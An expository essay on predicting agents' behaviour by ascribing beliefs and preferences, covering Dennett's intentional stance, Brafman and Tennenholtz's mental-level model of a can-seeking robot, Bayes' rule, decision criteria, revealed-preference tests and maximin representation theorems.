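# When behaviour can be predicted from ascribed beliefs and goals: representable behaviour and methodical belief change

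## Predicting behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals

People often predict what a person, an animal or a machine will do by ascribing beliefs and goals to it and working out what an agent with them would do. If a mouse sees a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, almost anyone can predict which way it will go. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the reasoning in *Intentional Systems* (1971). The observer ascribes to the mouse beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, along with desires to eat and to avoid danger, and works out what would be appropriate for it to do. By contrast, predicting "When the snow comes, that branch will break" requires some knowledge of wood and weight, but no assumptions about what the branch wants.

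Predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals depends on conditions that people seldom state. The computer scientists Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz identified two of them in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* (1995). Some set of beliefs and goals must account for the agent's past behaviour, and the agent's beliefs must change in an orderly way as it learns more.

### Three stances

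Dennett sorted methods of prediction into three "stances". From the physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, as a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. This should work for anything in principle, but nobody could predict a chess computer's move this way, because it would mean tracing the energy of each keystroke through all the circuits.

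In the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the thing has a certain design and will work as designed. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. The observer can tell when it will ring by looking at the dial, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction holds only while the clock works properly. If the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, the observer has to go back to physics.

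An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have given its situation and what desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett's first example was again the chess computer. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the code, and an opponent could predict their moves better by working out what the best move would be. Like the design stance, this method requires the machine to work as designed, but it also requires the design to be good. A weakness in the program's play will make the prediction wrong even if every part is working.

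The predictions are also coarse. In a typical chess position the intentional stance seldom picks out a single move, though it may cut a long list of legal moves down to half a dozen worth considering. In exchange, the observer has much less to calculate, which Dennett illustrates with a telephone call. An Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the phone with her husband. He is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian with unlimited knowledge of physics makes the same prediction, but has to calculate everything on the way, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles from the house, so the Earthling's success without these calculations looks like magic to the Martian.

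This thought experiment shows how much work the intentional stance can save, but it doesn't measure how often such predictions come true. Dennett holds that the strategy works on people almost all the time, though he argues from familiar cases and doesn't count successes and failures.

His rule for choosing which beliefs to ascribe is to start with the truths that are relevant to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. The rule yields too many true beliefs, because people forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs, each of which needs its own explanation. When a prediction fails, people tend to revise the beliefs or goals they ascribed before they question the agent's rationality. They suppose, for example, that the agent didn't hear or may not know English. This is often the right correction, but it also lets an observer explain away nearly any single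 failure.

The AI researcher Allen Newell arrived at much the same idea from computer science in *The Knowledge Level* (1980). He proposed that computer systems have a level of description above the program, the knowledge level, at which behaviour depends only on what the system knows, what it wants and what it can do. At this level, a system selects an action if it knows that the action leads to one of its goals. Newell thought the level was a real feature of such systems, whereas he read Dennett as making it depend on the observer. But he also called it a radical approximation that often fails.

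### Ascribing beliefs to a system that may contain none

Ascribing a belief to a system means assigning it from outside, without claiming that the system stores anything of the kind. The usual example is a thermostat. An observer can describe it as believing that the room is too cold and wanting the room warmer, and so predict that it will turn on the boiler. The thermostat may contain only a metal strip that bends with the temperature. The ascription briefly describes the thermostat's state and what it will do next.

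Thermostats are simple enough that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to them. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, asked why anyone would ascribe beliefs to a program when they have its complete code and could settle any question about its behaviour by running it. One of his answers is that an observer who has the code usually cannot see the program's current state. Another is that a simulation of the program and its surroundings may run a billion times too slowly to be useful. It may also be easier to find a fault by first diagnosing it as a false belief and then looking for the code responsible. McCarthy expected that programs would need to ascribe mental qualities too. A program that plans trips has to treat travel agents and airline reservation computers as knowing things, and it should not have to find out how they store the information.

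The calculation is the same whether or not "belief" is the right word. Dennett points out that someone who prefers to talk about a chess computer's "information store" and "goal specifications" will predict the same move. Brafman and Tennenholtz take the same view of changes in belief. They ask how an outsider can model these changes in an agent whose own procedure may be "some complex assembler routine", whereas a large literature covers how an agent *should* revise its beliefs when it learns something.

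Dennett later separated two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people's behaviour has a real pattern that an observer can describe in terms of belief and desire. The second is that their brains contain a matching structure, with a distinct internal state for each belief. He thought the evidence for the first claim was overwhelming. He thought some version of the second would probably prove correct too, but that the reasons for it were much weaker and that the first did not depend on it.

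### Prediction in three steps

Brafman and Tennenholtz turned this practice into a procedure. They consider an observer who has watched an agent carry out part of a task, knows its goal and wants to predict its next action. The observer

1. builds a mental-level model of the agent from its past actions, that is, a description in terms of beliefs, preferences and a rule for choosing under uncertainty;
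2. revises the ascribed beliefs to allow for what the agent has observed since it last acted;
3. predicts the action that now looks best in the light of those beliefs.

In one example, a robot wants to take a short route to a can that is at A, B or C. It sets off along a path that would make sense if the can were at A or B, but would be a poor choice if C were also a serious possibility. An observer therefore ascribes to the robot the belief that the can is at A or B. Once the robot is close enough to see the can at B, the observer narrows the ascribed belief to B and predicts that the robot will turn towards it.

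Current software uses the same elements. *AutoToM* (2025), a system that answers questions about what agents think and want, begins by prompting for the variables that a question requires, chosen from the state of the world, the agent's observation of it, and the agent's belief, goal and action.

Brafman and Tennenholtz found two implicit assumptions in the procedure. The first is that the observer can model the agent's behaviour with a mental-level model. Suppose the robot drives in circles. No belief about where the can is would make circling the shortest way to it, so the observer has no model to revise or predict from. The observer could explain the circling by ascribing a goal of driving in circles, but the procedure takes the goal as known. Brafman and Tennenholtz offer a heuristic argument that machines can generally be modelled this way. People build devices for a purpose and on certain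 assumptions about the world, so a device will tend to act as if it shared its designer's goals and beliefs. The argument would be weaker for a device that does not work as its designer intended.

The other assumption is that the agent's beliefs change methodically. Suppose the robot gets near enough to see that A is empty while B is still out of view, and then drives off to C. The first leg of the trip fits the belief "A or B", and the second fits the belief "C". But an observer who knew the first belief and that the robot had seen A empty would have had no reason to expect the second, and so could not have revised the model to predict the drive to C. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that unless the new belief can somehow be built from the old one and the observation, an observer has very little ability to predict what the agent will do.

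Belief change can be methodical without being correct. For example, an agent that disregarded every unwelcome report would reason badly, but anyone who knew of this habit could still reliably predict its behaviour.

### Representation theorems

Representation theorems give general conditions under which behaviour fits a model of beliefs and preferences. Each proves that whenever choices meet certain conditions, there are numbers that reproduce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts with the simplest one, using a traveller who ranks holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Suppose the traveller can compare any two of the cities (completeness), and whenever one city is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third (transitivity). Then each city can be given a number, its utility,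 so that the traveller always prefers the city with the higher number. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when both conditions hold. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff, no such numbers exist, because Amsterdam's number would have to be higher than itself.

These numbers carry only the order. For a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, 1, 2 and 3 serve as well as 1, 2 and 50. To measure how much better one city is than another, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought in lotteries in 1944. Let Amsterdam count as 0 and Cardiff as 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets

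3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4,

which is the lottery's expected utility: each prize's utility multiplied by its chance, then added up. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if preferences among lotteries meet some further conditions, an observer can represent the agent as always choosing the highest expected utility.

The chances in these lotteries are known from the start. Other theorems derive the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, and these matter most for ascribing beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe the typical form. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, exactly one assignment of probabilities and one of utilities (apart from the choice of scale) will reproduce those preferences when options are ranked by expected utility. The observer can read the probabilities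 as beliefs and the utilities as desires. The constraints are demanding, and Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, notes that the agents these theorems seem to suit are highly idealised, with infinitely precise degrees of belief and knowledge of every truth that reasoning alone could establish.

Some models don't need probabilities. For example, the belief ascribed to the robot was a set of places where the can might be. For models of this kind, *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) characterises a class of "goal-seeking" agents for which a model exists, and proposes two criteria for choosing between models that fit equally well.

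### Bayes' rule

For the revision step the observer needs a rule that gives new beliefs from old beliefs and an observation. Where beliefs are probabilities, the standard one is Bayes' rule. The probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence came in, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H were true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence.

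Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the can being at A and 0.4 to its being at B, and has a poor camera. When the can is at B, the camera signals "B" 90 per cent of the time. When the can is at A, it wrongly signals "B" 20 per cent of the time. If the camera now signals "B", the overall probability of that signal was 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48, of which 0.36 comes from the can being at B. The new probability of B is therefore 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, so the robot should now consider B more likely than A. An observer who knows the old probabilities and the camera's error rates can work this out before the robot turns.

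With a perfect camera, the probability of B would go to 1. This limiting case resembles the rule Brafman and Tennenholtz studied for beliefs without probabilities, in which the agent discards the possibilities that the new information excludes and keeps the rest. Both rules fail if the agent observes something it had already ruled out. P(E) is then zero, so the formula is undefined, and the rule without probabilities leaves no possibilities to keep.

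### Fit, prediction and real belief

A model can easily fit an agent's behaviour and still be useless for predicting it. Even a model that predicts well may be wrong about what goes on inside the agent. Dennett illustrates the first point with the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This model fits everything the lectern has ever done and correctly predicts that it will stay put, but everyone knew that already and chose the beliefs and desires to match.

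There is less agreement on whether a system really has the beliefs that help predict its behaviour. Meacham and Weisberg observe that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, although it is not a human teller. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, and so his actions, unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. A representation theorem assigns beliefs and desires on the basis of preferences alone, so it still assigns Holmes his old ones. Meacham and Weisberg argue that ruling out such a mind as impossible requires a further assumption tying beliefs and desires to preferences, which the theorem does not supply.

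Dennett would concede less here, because on his account a believer is just a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. The disagreement matters a good deal for the philosophy of mind, but much less for predicting what Holmes will do next, since the old ascription, false or not, still gives the right answer about Irene Adler. For that purpose a model only has to fit and predict, and the theorems and experiments on ascribed belief can test both without settling what a belief is.

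## A formal model of ascription, worked through on one robot

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1994), in *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling*, set out the parts of a mental-level model and how they relate to an agent's behaviour. A year later, in work on prediction, they illustrated the model with a robot looking for a can at location A, B or C. The robot can recognise the can from 2 metres away.

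Brafman and Tennenholtz give approximate distances of 11 metres from the start to A and 4 metres from A to B. Finding the best routes requires a full layout, so suppose A, B and C are in a row from left to right, spaced 4 metres apart. The robot starts 9.2 metres from the row, opposite the point halfway between B and C. A is then 11 metres from the start, and B and C are each 9.4 metres from it.

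### States, worlds and policies

The agent's *local state* is all the information it has at a given moment. For the robot, this is its position reading and whether it has seen the can. The *environment state* is everything else that matters, which here is only the can's location. A *possible world* is a combination of the two that could occur. For example, the robot cannot be at A with the can in front of it and not have seen the can, so that combination is not a possible world. At the start there are three possible worlds, one for each place the can might be.

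The robot's actions are movements in various directions, and each action has a fixed result in each world. The model can still represent chance, because a modeller can treat a random event as part of the environment state that the agent has not yet observed. A *run* is a sequence of worlds that begins at one of the possible starting worlds and in which some action leads from each world to the next.

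A *policy* gives the agent's action in each local state. Because the action depends only on the local state, the robot must act the same way in any two worlds it cannot tell apart. It will therefore set off in the same direction wherever the can is, so an observer can treat that direction as evidence of what the robot believes.

### Knowledge and belief

An agent *knows* a fact if the fact holds in every possible world compatible with its local state. The robot has an accurate position reading, so it knows where it is, but at the start it does not know where the can is, because all three worlds are compatible with what it has seen. If its local state kept no record of where it had looked, it would stop knowing that A was empty as soon as it drove away.

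Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, define knowledge in much the same way for processors that exchange messages over a network. On this definition a processor knows all the facts that follow from its information, even if it never works them out. They suggest that for some purposes one might instead say that a processor knows a fact only if its database contains that fact.

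Belief is more selective. A *belief assignment* gives each local state a non-empty set of worlds that the agent treats as plausible. These worlds must be compatible with the local state and consistent with the agent's own past actions. At the start, the robot could have any of seven belief sets. If its set is {A, B}, it treats only the worlds in which the can is at A or B as plausible, even though it has no information that rules out C and the can may in fact be there.

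People hold many everyday beliefs of this kind. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* gives the example "my car is parked where I left it". Drivers can easily imagine that someone has stolen the car, but they seldom allow for it. The paper distinguishes knowledge from belief in the same way, by requiring only knowledge to be true.

### Utilities and perceived outcomes

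A utility function assigns a number to each way a run could continue. The robot's goal is to find the can by a short route, and its utility function is

utility = 30 − metres travelled to the can.

If the robot knew which world it was in, it could rate each policy by a single number. When it considers several worlds plausible, each policy has a list of utilities, one for each of those worlds, called its *perceived outcome*. Suppose the plausible worlds are A and B, and the policy is to go to A and then, if the can isn't there, to B. The robot travels 11 metres if the can is at A and 11 + 4 = 15 metres if it is at B, so the perceived outcome is (19, 15). The list has no entry for C, which the robot doesn't consider plausible, even if the policy would turn out badly there.

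Another policy makes better use of the robot's eyesight by sending it first to the point halfway between A and B, which is 10 metres from the start and 2 metres from each of them. From there the robot can see the can in either place and drive straight to it. It travels 12 metres in both worlds, which gives (18, 18).

### Decision criteria

The first list is better if the can is at A and worse if it is at B, so the robot needs a *decision criterion* to choose between them. Under maximin, it compares the worst entries and chooses (18, 18), because 18 is more than 15. Under the principle of indifference, it compares the averages and makes the same choice, because 18 is more than 17.

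Criteria often disagree. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, give an example with four actions, each of which is the best by a different criterion:

| Action | Utility in world 1 | Utility in world 2 | Criterion that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 60 | 10 | minmax regret |
| a2 | 40 | 20 | competitive ratio |
| a3 | 30 | 21 | maximin |
| a4 | 70 | 1 | maximax |

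Maximax ranks actions by their best entry alone. Minmax regret measures how far each action falls short of the best action in each world, and selects the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. For a1 the shortfalls are 70 − 60 = 10 and 21 − 10 = 11, so the largest is 11. The largest shortfalls for the other actions are 30, 40 and 20, so minmax regret selects a1. The competitive ratio instead divides the best action's value in each world by the value of the action being judged. It selects a2, whose largest ratio, 70/40 = 1.75, is the smallest.

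Utilities mean little apart from a decision criterion. Suppose one action yields 1 in each of a hundred worlds, and another yields 1,000 in ninety-nine of them and 0 in the last. A maximin agent takes the first. This choice seems absurd if the numbers are dollars, but not if they are utilities an observer has ascribed to a maximin agent, because the 0 then stands for an outcome the agent will give up any chance of a gain to avoid.

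### The agency hypothesis

The *agency hypothesis* connects these parts to behaviour. It is the assumption that in every local state the agent follows a policy whose perceived outcome is, by its own decision criterion, at least as good as that of any other available policy. The agent's beliefs don't have to be true, so a robot that wrongly believes the can is at A satisfies the hypothesis by driving straight to A.

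Taken strictly, the hypothesis makes no allowance for slips, so a single pointless swerve can leave the observer with no belief set that fits. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a softer version, in which actions are only approximately rational given the agent's beliefs and goal. The agent is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that it chooses an option of utility U with probability

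P(option) = exp(β × U) / (the sum of exp(β × U′) over all the options, where U′ is each option's utility).

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best option. Suppose the robot has only the two policies above and rates them by their averages, 18 and 17. With β = 0 it chooses at random. With β = 1 it takes the better policy 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99 per cent. An observer who sees the robot take the worse policy can then treat {A, B} as less likely without rejecting it.

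Observers also have to decide what to expect of an agent that has already made a mistake. *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions* (Lang, 2004) gives the example of an agent that wants to reach one point in a network but starts by going down a dead end. An observer who assumes that the whole route must be optimal cannot predict what the agent will do next, but one who assumes only that it will take the best route from where it is now can predict that it will turn back.

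### Ascribing a belief to the robot

The agency hypothesis relates beliefs, utilities, a decision criterion and behaviour. An observer who has three of these can look for values of the fourth that make the hypothesis true. Ascribing beliefs is therefore a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the observer takes the agent's situation, policy, utility function and decision criterion as given and looks for a belief assignment under which the policy is optimal. In practice the observer sees only part of the policy, namely the actions the agent took in the local states it reached.

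Suppose the robot uses maximin and sets off towards the point halfway between A and B. The observer can test each belief set by looking for a route that would have been better if the robot had held it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a robot heading for a halfway point doesn't turn until it gets there. If it finds nothing at A or B, it must travel another 6 metres to C, 16 in all.

| Plausible worlds | Utilities on the observed route | Better route | Utilities on the better route |
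|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | (18) | straight to A | (19) |
| {B} | (18) | straight to B | (20.6) |
| {A, B} | (18, 18) | none | – |
| {B, C} | (18, 14) | halfway between B and C | (18.8, 18.8) |
| {A, B, C} | (18, 18, 14) | halfway between B and C | (14.8, 18.8, 18.8) |

A robot that was sure of A or sure of B would have driven straight there. A robot choosing between B and C would have headed for the gap between them, which is closer and from which it could see both places. The set {A, B, C} also fails, because maximin ranks routes by their worst case, which is 14 on the observed route and 14.8 on the route between B and C. It comes closest to fitting, since the observed route does well in two of its three worlds. The two remaining sets, {C} and {A, C}, also fail, so the observer ascribes {A, B}.

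Turning as soon as a place came into view would shorten several of these routes, but all the rejected sets would still be rejected. The best heading for {A, B} would also stay within half a degree of the halfway point. Brafman and Tennenholtz reach the same answer from a drawing of the path. They reject {A, B, C} on the grounds that a path up the middle would have been better, and they note that the ascription also works under the principle of indifference.

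The case against {A, B, C} depends on a difference of less than a metre. If the robot had started directly opposite B, the two halfway points would have been equally far away, and {A, B, C} would also have fitted the path. Several belief sets often fit the same behaviour, and the choice between them can affect predictions.

### From the ascribed belief to a prediction

Having ascribed the belief {A, B}, the observer can predict that the robot will keep going until it can see whether the can is at A or B. If the robot then sees the can at B, the observer narrows the ascribed belief to {B}.

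The observer can now compare the robot's options using the revised belief. Driving straight to B from the halfway point would make the total distance 12 metres and the utility 18. Going to A first would make the distance 16 metres and the utility 14. The observer therefore predicts that the robot will turn right, towards B. If the robot had seen the can at A, the same reasoning would have predicted a left turn, so the observer has to know what the robot saw to predict which way it will turn.

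### What the observer must already know

To infer the robot's belief from its path, the observer needs to know the robot's goal, its decision criterion, the actions available to it, what those actions do and what the robot can perceive. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model supplies much of this. Given a description of the situation, it produces, for example, the agent's possible beliefs and goals, the costs of its actions and the objects it can observe.

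If the observer is wrong about the goal, the ascribed beliefs may be useless. Suppose the robot is heading for a charging point beyond the gap between A and B. Its path would then make sense whatever it believed about the can. An observer who thought it was looking for the can would still ascribe {A, B} and wrongly expect it to turn when the can came into view.

Errors in ascribed beliefs can also cause errors in ascribed goals. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people whose actions seem clumsy because they misunderstand how a machine responds to its controls. Their method starts from tasks with known goals and finds the beliefs about the machine under which a person's actions would be close to optimal. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and the recovered beliefs explained their actions better than the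 game's real physics did. In a separate simulation, an algorithm could not learn its users' goals when it assumed they understood their world correctly, but it could when it used the recovered beliefs.

An observer who assumes the wrong decision criterion can ascribe too much certainty to an agent. In the table of four actions, a maximin agent that considers both worlds plausible will choose a3. An observer who assumes that the agent uses maximax would expect it to choose a4 if it considered world 1 plausible, and so concludes that it has ruled world 1 out.

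The observer's assumption about how the agent ranks plans matters in a similar way. Lang gives a logical example, restated here with two lamps, X and Y, neither of which the agent can see. The agent wants X to be on. It can flip either switch, check whether Y is on or check whether both lamps are on, and it begins by flipping Y. Although its goal concerns only X, this makes sense if the agent believes that Y is off and has no idea about X, because once Y is on, checking whether both lamps are on will reveal whether X is. If the observer assumes only that the agent avoids plans with useless steps, flipping Y also fits a belief that exactly one lamp is on. If the observer assumes that the agent wants the fewest steps, that belief no longer fits, because the agent could have found out about X just by checking Y.

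Any method that infers people's goals from their behaviour has to assume some relationship between the two. Most assume that people act optimally apart from random noise. Most also assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, although a good deal of research suggests that they don't. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no realistic model of people will be free of such errors, so it is important to know whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred goal. They derive exact conditions under which the standard models tolerate a given error.

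Mistakes about the available actions are easy to overlook, because the observer has to know what the agent could have done as well as what it did. If a barrier had left the robot no route except the one between A and B, its path would have given no evidence about its beliefs, but an observer who hadn't noticed the barrier would still have ascribed {A, B}. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one the shopper noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

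Freedman and colleagues then measured the effect of such mistakes in simulations on small grid maps with some lava squares. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the person's preferences while assuming a different set. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake they tested, so the mistakes often did no harm. The average loss was 0.23 points when the robot's assumed set included all of the person's real routes plus a better one. It was 2.06, with a worst case of nearly 25, when the assumed set added a better route but left out some of the real ones.

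In one case of that kind, the person could take only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route the robot thought possible was shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person liked both lava and long journeys, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest it may be safer for an observer to assume too many options than too few.

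## Which behaviour can be represented by beliefs and preferences

Behaviour is *representable* if some beliefs and preferences would make it the best choice under a stated decision criterion. An observer may be right about an agent's goal, options and decision criterion and still find that no beliefs account for what it does, as with the robot that drives in circles. Several theorems give exact conditions for representability. Under some of them almost no possible pattern of behaviour is representable, while under a recent one every pattern is, because the theorems differ in how much the observer is free to make up.

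### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is the classic theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. According to *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996), economists use it to learn when they can model people with probabilities and utilities, and decision theorists use it to argue that people ought to maximise expected utility.

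Savage's observer sees preferences among *acts*. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. A bet that pays £10 if it rains and nothing otherwise is an act, and so is taking an umbrella. The observer needs the agent's preference between every two acts, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leaves a person soaked in sunshine and dry in a downpour. In outline, the axioms require that

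- the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive;
- states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to the preference between them (the sure-thing principle);
- the agent ranks outcomes in the same order whatever the state;
- the event it would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize;
- it is not indifferent between all outcomes, and the states divide finely enough that no single one matters much.

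If the axioms hold, the agent fits an expected-utility model, and only one set of probabilities will do.

An observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences between bets. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning £10 if a coin lands heads and winning £10 if it lands tails, and is also indifferent between £10 bets on any of the four results of two tosses. If it prefers a £10 bet on rain to one on two heads, but prefers a £10 bet on heads in one toss to the bet on rain, its probability of rain lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Bets on longer series of tosses can narrow this range as far as the observer likes, which is why the states have to be finely divisible.

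The method works only if £10 is worth as much to the agent in the rain as in the dry. An agent who would need a taxi in wet weather might bet on rain without thinking it likely. Savage's axioms lead to a model in which the value of an outcome does not depend on the state, so the observer can attribute the choice between two such bets to belief.

### Purchases that no utility function explains

Because nobody can collect a preference between every two acts, economists who study consumers work from a finite list of purchases and the prices at the time. They ask whether the shopper could have been buying the best bundle she could afford each time. Beliefs play little part, because the shopper can see the goods and the prices.

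Without some restriction on preferences, any behaviour can be represented. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits every possible list of purchases, since it makes all bundles equally good and so makes every purchase optimal. The usual restriction is that close to any bundle there is another that the shopper would like better. This rules out constant functions and implies that she spends her whole budget.

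Under that restriction, if she buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, x is *revealed preferred* to y. If y would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because she could have bought something slightly better than y for the price of x. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences that contains a strict one.

Two purchases are enough to break it:

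| | Price of rice per kg | Price of lentils per kg | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | 4 kg rice, 1 kg lentils | £9 | £6 |
| Week 2 | £1 | £2 | 1 kg rice, 4 kg lentils | £9 | £6 |

In week 1 the shopper chose the rice-heavy bundle although the lentil-heavy one was £3 cheaper, and in week 2 she chose the lentil-heavy bundle although the rice-heavy one was £3 cheaper. To represent both choices, a utility function would have to give each bundle a higher utility than the other, which is impossible.

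A shopper who made the same two purchases in the opposite weeks would satisfy GARP, because each week she would have spent £6 when the other bundle cost £9.

A shopper who maximises utility satisfies GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. Any finite list of purchases that satisfies GARP fits some utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave (so the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the weighted average of their utilities). Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003) conclude in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* that no finite set of purchases could refute these three extra assumptions.

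The proof turns on finding a utility φ for each purchase and a positive number λ for each week, which acts as the value of an extra pound that week. For every pair of weeks i and j they must satisfy

φⱼ ≤ φᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of purchase j at week i's prices − cost of purchase i at week i's prices).

For the shopper in the table this gives φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − 3λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − 3λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible. For the shopper who bought the bundles in the opposite weeks, the signs change, and the conditions are φ₂ ≤ φ₁ + 3λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ + 3λ₂. Setting φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = 1 and both λs to 1 satisfies them. The observer can then define the utility of any bundle x as the smaller of the two values of

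φᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of x at week i's prices − amount spent in week i).

But φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0 would have worked just as well. The purchases are consistent with either a taste for rice or a taste for lentils. When no purchase is revealed preferred to any other, the observer can rank them in any order, so Fostel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the constructed utility function.

An algorithm can check GARP in time proportional to n³, where n is the number of purchases, even though the number of possible cycles grows exponentially with n. Researchers have applied the test to people and to AI models. A consistent shopper can fail it when goods are sold only in whole units, because the money left over from buying a cheaper bundle may be too little to buy anything else. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, this problem disappears if she can also buy at least one divisible good,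 even one the observer doesn't see.

### Agents that choose by the worst case

Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted a theorem like Savage's for agents without probabilities. In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (2000), they consider an agent that makes a single choice, and they identify each local state with the set of worlds the agent considers possible. The observer knows the agent's whole policy. The policy fits maximin if one can assign a value to each action in each world so that the agent always takes the action whose worst value, across the worlds it considers possible, is highest.

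These values are assigned to an action and a world together, whereas Savage assigns utilities to outcomes. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this by arguing that the only thing anyone can physically observe is an agent's choice of action, such as the signal a robot sends to its motors. Their observer also does not need the agent's preferences among imaginary acts.

One of their examples is a rule for wearing a sweater when the weather may be cold, mild or hot:

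| What the agent knows | Wears a sweater? |
|---|---|
| cold | yes |
| mild | no |
| hot | no |
| cold or mild | yes |
| cold or hot | no |
| mild or hot | no |
| nothing | no |

The following values reproduce all seven choices:

| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| No sweater | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If the weather may be cold or mild, for example, the worst value is 2 with a sweater and 1 without. If hot weather is also possible, the worst value with a sweater falls to 0. This agent minds being overdressed in the heat more than being cold.

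A policy is *closed under unions* if, whenever the agent takes the same action for two sets of worlds U and W, it also takes that action when all it knows is that the world is in U or W. The policy of any agent that uses maximin has this property. Suppose action a has a better worst case than action b in U and also in W. The worst case of a over both sets together is its worst case in one of them, say U. The worst case of b in U is even worse, and adding the worlds in W cannot improve it.

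Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that when an agent has two actions to choose from and no ties, closure under unions is also sufficient for its policy to fit maximin.

The closure condition excludes some policies for carrying an umbrella. Suppose a woman takes her umbrella if she knows it will rain, takes it if she knows it will stay dry (perhaps for shade), and leaves it at home if she doesn't know. She makes the same choice for {rain} and {dry}, so closure requires that choice for {rain, dry} too. No assignment of values can represent her policy, because taking the umbrella would have to be better than leaving it both in rain and in dry weather, yet have the lower worst case.

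The condition becomes very hard to meet as the number of worlds grows. With two actions, 6 of the 8 possible policies are closed under unions when there are two worlds, 26 of 128 when there are three, and 150 of 32,768 when there are four. With many worlds, a policy picked at random would almost certainly fail, so an observer learns something about an agent whose behaviour meets the condition.

Agents with more than two actions must also meet a second condition, which rules out cycles. To check it, the observer needs to know the agent's whole ranking of the actions in each local state, including what it would do if its first choice were unavailable. Say that doing a in world s is *worse* than doing b in world t if the agent prefers b in s, prefers a in t, and prefers b when it knows only that the world is s or t. The last preference shows that the agent minds doing b in t less than doing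 a in s. Within a single world, doing a is worse than doing b if the agent prefers b there. The condition is that whenever a chain of these comparisons links two cases that the agent's choices also compare directly, the direct comparison agrees with the chain.

Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate this with a person who can ski, walk or jog in snow, rain or warm weather. Suppose his choices show that jogging in warm weather is worse than skiing in rain, which is worse than walking in snow. Suppose also that he prefers walking to jogging when it is warm, and jogging to walking when it snows. Then if he knows only that it will be warm or snowy, he must prefer walking. If he preferred jogging, walking in snow would be worse than jogging in warm weather. The three comparisons would then form a circle, and each case, like each of the shopper's two bundles, would need a value higher than its own.

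For any finite number of actions, a policy fits maximin if and only if it satisfies both closure under unions and this acyclicity condition. A slightly more elaborate version of the theorem allows for ties.

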